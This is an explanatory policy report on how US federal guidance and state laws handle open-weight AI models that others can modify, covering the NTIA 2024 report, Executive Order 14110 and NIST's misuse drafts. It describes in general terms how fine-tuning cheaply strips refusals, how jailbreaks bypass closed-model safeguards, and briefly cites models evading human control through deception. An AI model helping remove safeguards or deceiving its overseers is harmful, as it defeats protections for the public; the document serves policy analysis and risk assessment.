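# How United States guidance and state laws treat open-weight models that others may modify

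## What others can do to a released model, and which US texts address it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Google, Mistral and many smaller developers publish such models, and OpenAI did so in 2025 with gpt-oss. Other developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training process, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI produced that framework jointly.

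Federal agencies and several state legislatures have written rules or advice for developers of the most capable models. Open weights make such texts harder to draft because anyone who has the weights can alter them, so the versions people later run may differ from the model the developer tested before release.

### Weights and irreversible release

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they make up most of the model's parameters. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. A large language model has billions of weights. After training, the weights are stored in a set of files, which people can copy and send like any others.

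The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on communications policy. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), publishing a model's weights lets other people customize the model beyond what its developer intended, and the developer can no longer control or see how it is used. Users can also run the model on their own machines without sending their data to anyone, which is an advantage for a hospital or a bank.

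A company that sells access to a model through an API can read requests, filter them and close accounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that when someone runs published weights on a personal computer or a rented server, the developer by default sees nothing. Some oversight remains. Companies that specialize in hosting models know which ones they run, and very large models tend to need commercial data centers, so a takedown request may still reach some users.

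A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. The site could delete its copy, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working, and their owners could pass them on. Mistral went further with its model Mixtral 8x7b and published the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

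### Fine-tuning, removed refusals and added tools

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data. For example, a university department could take a model that writes good English but poor Welsh, train it on Welsh text, and produce a version that writes Welsh well. The department needs far less computing power, money and skill than the original developer did, because the model already has most of its abilities. Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful skills. NTIA suggests that fine-tuning on material about cyber operations could help attackers, especially those who attack often enough to have good training data of their own.

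Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests, such as a request to write an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. Someone with the weights can train the model on a collection of such requests, each followed by a compliant answer, until it stops refusing. The model need not learn anything new about fraud, because it could already write the email. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to defeat, because the user can leave them switched off.

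These two uses of fine-tuning overlap. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. The department with the Welsh model might therefore unknowingly publish a model with weaker refusals than the one it downloaded.

Tool integration connects a model to software such as a browser, a code interpreter or a database, without changing the model's weights. For example, a model on its own can only guess at the contents of a journal article published after its training ended. A program around the model, called a scaffold, can run a search query that the model writes and add the article's text to the model's input, so that the model can answer questions from the article. A scaffold can also give the model a memory of earlier work and let it retry a task after reading an error message.

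A downstream modifier, meaning anyone other than the original developer who changes a released model or builds on it, can combine all of these techniques. Other techniques include merging two models and pruning away part of one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have studied these much less than fine-tuning as ways around a model's defenses.

### Why a test of the published model can understate the risk

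Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about dangerous chemistry before releasing it. The model refuses 95 and answers two of the other five correctly, scoring 2 out of 100. Someone else then trains the model not to refuse. It now attempts all 100 questions and gets 40 right, because the knowledge was already in the weights. Fine-tuning it on chemistry papers raises the score to 55, and adding a search tool raises it to 70. These numbers are invented, but research supports each step.

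Removing a released model's refusals costs little. Casper and colleagues find that modifiers have repeatedly undone the best available safety training within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustment to the weights. Methods designed to resist such tampering have lasted several hundred steps at most when people other than their inventors attacked them. Some models whose developers filtered the training data have resisted thousands of steps, but even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

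On added ability, the same survey cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, along with longer reasoning, raised models well above their advertised performance. Tools can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had filtered material about biological threats. The model lacked that knowledge, but it still answered questions about these threats effectively when they placed a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in its input. Testing the model alone would not have shown what it could do with such material.

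Evaluators can narrow the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning to try to get the best performance out of a model before anyone else does. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends elicitation and suggests a margin of safety for what it misses. Few developers of open-weight models seem to do this much. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported having run hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

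Published test results are not necessarily all far too low. Simple tests can also exaggerate, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a danger that appears in a simple benchmark may vanish under realistic conditions. Serious harm usually requires equipment, materials and practical skill that no model supplies. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that Tse and colleagues think the risk from modifying them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field but has a search tool does as well on complex, real tasks as one that has that knowledge. Human experts search better than novices, so the model without the knowledge may well do worse. An assessment of the unmodified model at release cannot settle these matters, since it measures neither the altered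 weights nor the added tools.

### Marginal risk

Even an accurate measure of what a modified model can do does not show how much risk its release adds. Marginal risk is the risk that a thing adds to what is already possible without it, and the baseline is the situation used for comparison. Suppose a hardware store begins to sell bolt cutters, which thieves can use on bicycle locks. If three other stores on the street already sell them, the town's bicycles are hardly less safe than before. The marginal risk is greater if no other store within a day's drive sells them, because thieves gain a tool they lacked.

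Kapoor and colleagues brought this idea into the debate on open models. They define marginal risk as how much an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse that people had attributed to open models, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly had not made this comparison. For example, a study might show that a model gives instructions for something dangerous but not check whether a search engine gives them too.

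How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a new store sells bolt cutters in a town where one of the existing stores only lends them and has a clerk supervise their use. Whether the new store adds much risk then depends on whether supervised cutters are treated as equivalent to cutters a customer takes home. A closed model with working safeguards is rather like the supervised cutters. NTIA therefore compares open models with closed models and other technology, and for some policy choices also with the open models already in circulation.

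A new release adds little risk if anyone could instead fine-tune an equally capable open model that is already available. But a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could pass this comparison every time while the total risk climbed. NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The baseline for this comparison also moves quickly. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

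Modification further complicates this calculation. The relevant comparison is between a search engine and the model after someone has fine-tuned it and connected it to that search engine, but a developer may instead compare the search engine with its unmodified model and find no difference.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. The definition also requires that the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious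 risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The words "could be easily modified to exhibit" extend the definition to cover what a model could do after modification. To conclude that the definition does not apply, a developer must therefore consider what somebody else could make of the model with modest effort, as well as how poorly the published version performs at dangerous tasks. The definition's closing sentence adds that a model still qualifies if it reaches users with technical safeguards against its unsafe capabilities, so refusals that a modifier can train away do not exempt it.

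The order does not define "easily", and what is easy changes over time. In its request for public comment in the Federal Register (2024), NTIA noted that fine-tuning requires less and less computing power. A model could therefore come to meet the definition years after its release, even if nobody had changed its weights. It is also unclear whether adding tools counts as modifying a model. The order distinguishes an "AI model", which is a component, from an "AI system", which includes software and tools, and the phrase about modification applies to the model. A strict reader could conclude that connecting a model to a browser modifies only the system.

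Section 4.6 of the order dealt directly with published weights. It acknowledged both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks of fine-tuning and removing safeguards, among other things. This led to NTIA's report. Another section called for testing guidelines, which led to the NIST draft. A third required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that state legislators later used.

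President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with many other executive actions, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The definition lost its force as presidential policy, but it remains in documents by NTIA and the AI Safety Institute, which had both copied it. The institute was still collecting comments on its draft at the time, and they were due by March 15, 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the order's tasks have since returned in similar form in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. It describes the newer order as widening voluntary oversight without a licensing requirement.

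### The texts and the questions

The main US texts that bear on modified open-weight models, in order of date, differ a good deal in legal weight:

- **July 2024:** NTIA report on widely available model weights. Report, with recommendations to the government.
- **September 2024:** California's SB 1047. Vetoed bill.
- **January 2025:** NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Voluntary draft.
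- **September 2025:** California's SB 53. Law in force since January 2026.
- **December 2025:** New York's RAISE Act. Signed law, in force from January 1, 2027.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409. Executive order, with voluntary oversight of frontier models.
- **July 2026:** Illinois's SB 315. Signed law, in force from January 1, 2027.

Three questions apply to every text: how it treats fine-tuning after release, how it treats tools that others add, and what baseline it uses to measure added risk.

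## The NTIA report of 2024

NTIA wrote its report on open weights for President Biden, as Executive Order 14110 required. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332, from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI and from academics, trade groups and civil-society organizations. It also held two public events. The report came out on July 30, 2024. It draws largely on this feedback and on published research, and describes no new tests of models.

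NTIA concluded that the evidence was too thin to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It had weighed three policies: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring risks while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and kept restriction available for later. In a press release that day, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness". In the report, it was more guarded and declined to say whether open models bring more added risk than added benefit overall.

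The conclusion covers only dual-use foundation models as the executive order defined them, which NTIA reads as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The agency acknowledges that this boundary is awkward. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beats the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only the older model is above the threshold. Some of the best-documented harm also comes from small models. People have used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model with 860 million parameters, to make child sexual abuse material.

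### Three comparisons

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions, and it applies the same conditions to benefits:

1. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models with published weights than for such models with closed weights.
2. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as smaller ones.
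3. The risk from future open models goes beyond the risk from open models that people can already download.

According to NTIA, the comparison with existing open models matters most when the government is considering a restriction. Nobody can recall the models already in circulation, so banning a new model that is no more dangerous would achieve little.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that could help inexperienced criminals break into small businesses' computers. Researchers set up a practice network and ask groups of 100 volunteers to break in. In this example, whose numbers are invented, 5 volunteers succeed with a search engine, free hacking tools and a small AI model, and 8 succeed with a closed model whose provider blocks most such requests. After someone has trained away the open models' refusals, 17 succeed with the best one already released and 20 with the new one.

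The new model leads to 12 more successes than the closed model, 15 more than the search engine and other tools, and 3 more than the older open model. The difference of 3 would matter most to an official deciding whether to ban the new model, because after a ban criminals would still have the older open model, which leads to 17 successes.

The result depends on testing the altered model. If the researchers tested the new model as published, with its refusals in place, perhaps only 7 volunteers would succeed. The model would then look slightly safer than the closed one, and the risk would fail the first comparison. NTIA's three conditions do not specify which version to test.

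Few people have made such measurements. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess on the available evidence. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open-weight models with closed models and existing tools.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The comparison with existing open models has a weakness that shows up over several releases. Suppose the new model in the example is the fifth in a series. Before the first release, 5 out of 100 volunteers could break in, and each release has raised that number by 3.

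| Open model released | Successes out of 100 | Added since the previous release | Added since before the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | – |
| First | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 17 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 20 | 3 | 15 |

Officials who had decided to act only when a release added 5 or more successes would never have acted, even though the number of successes quadrupled. If they had compared each release with the original 5 successes, they would have acted at the second.

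A developer could also stay under the threshold by publishing a large improvement in small steps. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that the number of developers matters, because if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the developer's previous one.

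NTIA partly anticipated the problem when it warned against distributing an unsafe system just because others exist. The principle is sound, but it does not set a point at which an official should stop. An official who accepts it must still decide whether 17 successes were already too many, and cannot decide that by comparison with the previous model.

The comparison with other technology does not supply a fixed baseline, even though search engines change slowly. A risk has to meet all three conditions, so a large increase over search engines does not count if the increase over the last open model is small. The comparison also includes small AI models, which keep improving, as Llama 3 8B did.

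It is better to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators set a stable threshold for total risk before they measure marginal risk. Otherwise, many small increases in risk could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed threshold could handicap developers who respect it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example, stopping after the second release holds the number at 11 only if nobody else publishes a model like the third. This is the best argument for NTIA's approach. The increase over existing open models is a reasonable estimate of what banning one model would achieve, but officials also need to know how dangerous the situation has become, and the increase is a poor guide to that.

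Developers face the same choice of baseline in their own safety policies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes companies that allow themselves to weaken safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company may do this mistakenly if it misjudges the competitor's model. Such mistakes should be rarer when the competitor's model is open, since anyone can download and test it, but a fair comparison still requires modifying both models with equal effort.

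*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if the baseline included competitors' future models, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### What the report covers on fine-tuning and tools

NTIA treated fine-tuning as central to the risk because it is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it expected this gap to widen. It cited researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several similar results, including one where researchers did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version, also for under $200. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy, so later users don't need the skill or money to remove them.

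Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the developer left out. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, but the same method could work with more dangerous ones. The center concluded that a developer's decision not to give a model dangerous capabilities is "far from final" once the model's weights are public.

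Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models. They can jailbreak a model, which means wording a request so that the model answers when it would normally refuse, or fine-tune it through an API if the provider allows this. Providers that allow fine-tuning can check customers' training data and mix in examples of safe behavior. According to NTIA, such measures do not work reliably on open models.

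The report has much less on added tools. It mentions that people can "augment" open models into more dangerous systems, but it mostly discusses the products that companies build around them, such as chatbots and search engines. It treats these products mainly as a benefit to competition, but warns that a model may accidentally introduce security holes into the software around it. A note adds that people can give an open model more permissions than its developer intended. In 2024, AI agents (models that take actions by themselves, usually through tools) were unreliable outside narrow tasks, and NTIA decided that it could not yet discuss them in depth. The report suggests monitoring agents' ability to affect the outside world, but it does not explain how to assess a model that someone has connected to tools.

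NTIA also did not know how much more an attacker gains by augmenting an open model than by jailbreaking a closed one, particularly for work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The difference could vary with the model's size, the type of system and the attacker's skill. In the break-in example, 8 volunteers succeeded with the closed model. If jailbreaking it were easy, that number might be 18, and publishing the new model's weights would add 2 successes instead of 12. The comparison therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards resist jailbreaking, as well as on what people can do to open models.

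### The 2024 finding on chemical and biological weapons

In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" on tasks related to these weapons compared with information on the internet. Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could find or do without it. This part of the report drew heavily on a RAND Corporation study in which teams planned simulated biological attacks.

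The sentence was worded more confidently than the text around it. Slightly earlier, NTIA had said it was unclear how the information from open models compared with what people could find through closed models and search engines. A note to the sentence gives a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. NTIA also expected that models with better multi-step reasoning or specialized training data might pose risks later.

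The finding applies to models from mid-2024, and later ones are much stronger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports on a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, practical know-how that written instructions tend to leave out. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

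A near-expert score on troubleshooting questions does not prove that a model gives people more help than the internet does, because a question-and-answer test does not compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The practical obstacles to building a weapon also remain. But such a model could plausibly help a novice in ways that a search engine cannot, so the NTIA's 2024 finding is not a reliable guide to current models.

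### Evidence that may come too late

NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its recommendation to gather evidence. Most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. The agency wrote that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence of a dangerous capability that would justify restricting weights might appear only after developers had built or released models with that capability. Developers could not then withdraw any open weights they had already released.

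The report proposed watching closed models for early warning. If leading closed models gain an ability first and open models follow some time later, the government can use the interval to prepare. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and recommended that the government measure it.

Commenters in 2024 gave different estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI argued that the lag was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

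More recent estimates are mostly shorter. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cited a UK government institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that one leading Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

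The estimates differ because they use different tests and models, and an average can hide a dangerous skill that spreads faster. Even eight months is a short time for a government. If a closed model first showed a dangerous ability in January and an open model matched it in September, officials would have only those months to notice the ability, confirm it, decide that it justified a restriction, find the legal authority and put a rule into force. If Congress had to pass a new law first, the rule would probably come too late. The early warning is useful only if the government has settled most of this in advance.

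### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA recommended that the government prepare in three steps, the first of which is to collect evidence. The government should encourage audits of leading models, and require them where appropriate and where it has the authority. It should also fund research and set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. For each serious risk, it should keep a file with indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

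The next step is to evaluate the evidence, including the lag between closed and open models. NTIA advises against relying only on size or computing power to decide which models need attention. It lists ten factors, including training data, versatility, number of users and results on specific tasks, but does not list fine-tuning separately.

The third step is for the government to act when a risk crosses its threshold and the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit. It could ban publication of a model's weights, allow the public to use the model only through a hosted service, or give the weights only to approved researchers. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any such restriction and thought that other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters, would often work better. It mentioned export law as one possible source of authority for restrictions.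 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain points.

An appendix shows how the steps might fit together for one risk, that AI allows more people inside the country to make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make it with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. They would then look up the possible responses in a grid:

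| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

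In the grid, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means restricting open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model, 2 means restricting particular materials, and 3 means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API. For example, if someone with a relevant master's degree could use a model to make the weapon from legally unrestricted materials sold by a specialty supplier, the government would consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

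The grid avoids the problem of the rising baseline because it depends on who can make the weapon with a model's help, however small the latest improvement was. If several releases each made the work slightly easier, the risk would eventually move from the doctorate column to the master's column, and the suggested response would change. But NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and did not propose actual thresholds.

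The template also gives little guidance on modified models. It suggests that evaluators start by red-teaming leading open and closed models (attacking them to find out what harm they could do), but it does not mention fine-tuning the open ones first or giving them tools. An evaluator who tested only the published version might place a model in the doctorate column when a week of modification would move it to the master's degree column.

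### What the government had done by late 2026

The government has acted on parts of this plan. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a federal estimate of the lag, as NTIA wanted. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also tested the cyber skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the most recent leading models in cyber skills. This comes close to the testing before publication that NTIA recommended, although Moonshot is a Chinese company and a US agency could hardly have stopped the release.

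For American models, federal policy has moved away from the recommendation. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open models from US companies and added that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework.

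No agency appears to have published the set of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA described. The government also does not know clearly which open models people use. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the US economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

### Supporters and critics

Advocates of openness welcomed the report. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Center for Democracy & Technology said that NTIA had "correctly concluded" that there was not yet enough evidence of new risks to justify restrictions. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), policy director Prem Trivedi praised the report's account of how open models benefit public safety, competition and research.

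The best argument for the conclusion is that a restriction would certainly have done some harm, while its benefits were uncertain. Outside researchers need the weights to study how models fail, so a ban would have cut off much of the evidence on whether one was necessary. Companies also adapt open models for cyber defense. And a US ban would not bind developers elsewhere. This last point has grown stronger since 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete with Chinese models on price and performance. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported in December that the Business Software Alliance had cited lower AI costs across many industries as a benefit of open models.

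The strongest objections apply to the report's reasoning, though some do not name the report. If evidence of danger tends to appear after an irreversible release, then requiring that evidence before any restriction means that some dangers will be discovered only once they cause harm. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of open models will become clear only after a major misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that developers may release a model more openly only as they demonstrate that it is safe.

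*marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory is not excused just because another one is equally careless. The comparison works well for accidents, since two careless laboratories can cause two separate outbreaks, but less well for deliberate misuse of open models. A criminal who switches from an old model to an equally capable new one does no more damage than before, so NTIA looked at what people could already download.

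NTIA was reasonable not to recommend a ban, given what models could do in mid-2024. Its case for waiting depended on the government building a monitoring system that could give warning in time, with thresholds that would trigger action. The government now has some of the measurements but no published thresholds to compare them with. Meanwhile, the lag between closed and open models has shrunk to a few months by most estimates.

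## NIST's draft misuse guidelines

In July 2024, the same month NTIA published its report for the government, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which advises developers. A longer second draft followed on January 15, 2025. Both drafts are voluntary guidance.

The guidelines cover deliberate misuse, such as developing weapons, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of real people without their consent, but not accidents. The institute wrote them for developers of both open and closed models, but several of the practices directly concern models that other people alter. NTIA's three conditions did not specify which version of a model to test, and the NIST drafts give a partial answer.

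### Still a draft in late 2026

The comment period on the second draft ended in March 2025, and NIST appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the draft since then. The guidelines were based partly on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. An October 2024 presidential memorandum on national security also required the institute to write guidance of this kind.

NIST has since turned to narrower documents about evaluating models, while AI 800-1 also covers what a developer should do with the results, including whether to release the model. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft numbered AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), another request for comments, came out on November 24 and is open until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the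 term federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under Executive Order 14434, as NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

### The seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify potential misuse risk before developing the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
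4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute offers example practices for each objective. A developer can use other methods and explain in writing why they work at least as well. Many recommendations start with "consider".

An example, in which all companies and numbers are invented, shows how the practices would apply to open weights. A company called Larch plans to train a language model with 70 billion parameters and publish its weights. Larch worries that criminals will use the model to break into small businesses' computers and demand ransoms.

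### Forecasting risk from proxy models

Larch has no model to test yet, so under Practice 1.1 it studies proxy models, which are models already in use that may have capabilities similar to those of its planned model. The institute recommends giving priority to proxies that many people have used and studied. Larch should find out how often people have misused them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have worked. If a weaker model already helps criminals, Larch should make that risk a priority in its own tests. If its forecast of the planned model's capabilities is uncertain, Larch should consider testing more often during training.

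Larch finds two candidates for a proxy model. Cedar is another company's open-weight model, published a year ago, and Birch is a closed model that does about as well on benchmarks. Cedar is the better proxy for this purpose because people have spent a year fine-tuning it and building scaffolds for it, so its history shows what may happen to Larch's weights. Birch's history also reflects its provider's filters and account bans, which Larch will not have. However, the institute defines proxy models by their capabilities, without advising developers to choose one released the same way.

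Practice 1.2 is to write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help and what harm would follow. Larch describes a small gang that must find a vulnerable computer, get into it, lock the files and collect the ransom. The model could help with most of these tasks, but perhaps not with moving the money. A government's hackers might use the same skills differently, so they would need a separate profile.

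Under Practice 1.3, Larch estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It should measure its model's marginal risk against a baseline that includes the tools criminals already have, such as existing models. Suppose gangs using Cedar and other tools succeed 40 times a month, at an average cost to the victim of $50,000, and Larch expects its model to raise the number to 46. The added harm is 6 × $50,000, or $300,000 a month. If Larch instead used a baseline without any modern AI, in which the gangs would succeed only 10 times a month, the added harm would be 36 × $50,000, or $1.8 million a month.

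Under the institute's wording, Larch arrives at the smaller figure because Cedar is an existing model. This baseline has the same weakness as NTIA's comparison with existing open models, because it rises with every release. Criminals can use a closed model such as Birch only as far as its safeguards let them, and the institute does not say whether the baseline should count Birch's normal behavior or its behavior after a jailbreak.

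### Planning and security before release

Under objective 2, Larch plans safeguards for each dangerous capability it expects (Practice 2.1), then sets aside the people, time and money to build and test them (Practice 2.2). The plan should include concrete steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate. A company that intends to publish weights needs to settle those steps early. If Larch has promised customers the weights by a set date and has no other way to offer the model, it will be under pressure to ignore a bad test result.

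Objective 3, on preventing model theft, is relevant even to a company that plans to give its model away. Until Larch has finished testing, it does not know whether publication is safe, and a thief could publish the weights before the company decides. Practice 3.1 is to assess the risk of theft, including by employees, and Practice 3.2 is to maintain enough security to prevent it. For example, Larch could require two people to approve any access to the weights. The institute advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy unless they can keep it secret.

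### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Practice 4.1 covers tests of dangerous capabilities. The institute recommends getting the best possible performance from the model "by adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". Larch sets up a practice network of 50 computers and counts how many the model can break into:

| Version tested | Computers broken into, out of 50 |
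|---|---|
| Model as Larch would publish it | 4 |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 12 |
| Also fine-tuned on hacking exercises | 16 |
| Also placed in a scaffold with hacking tools | 22 |

Cedar reaches 18 when Larch modifies it in the same ways. A company that tested only the version it planned to publish would report 4 and conclude that its model was far less dangerous than Cedar, when it is somewhat more dangerous.

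The institute also suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and moving to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. With an open-weight model, this works only if the evaluators first remove the model's refusals, which would otherwise hide its capabilities.

Even 22 may be too low. Larch's evaluators worked for three weeks, whereas criminals and hobbyists will have years. Where attackers could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the institute advises developers to "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results", but it gives no method. Larch could check whether its score was still rising when testing stopped. If the best score was 15 after the first week, 19 after the second and 22 after the third, the model could probably score higher with more work. It would be more reassuring if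 the score had stayed at 22 since the first week.

The institute also recommends checking test results against what is known about the real use of proxy models. Suppose security firms have traced very few actual break-ins to Cedar, despite its score of 18 out of 50. Perhaps real networks are harder to attack than the practice one, or gangs struggle with some other part of the crime. Or investigators may rarely discover which model a gang used, because someone running Cedar on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. Larch should therefore be cautious about treating a lack of reported misuse as good news.

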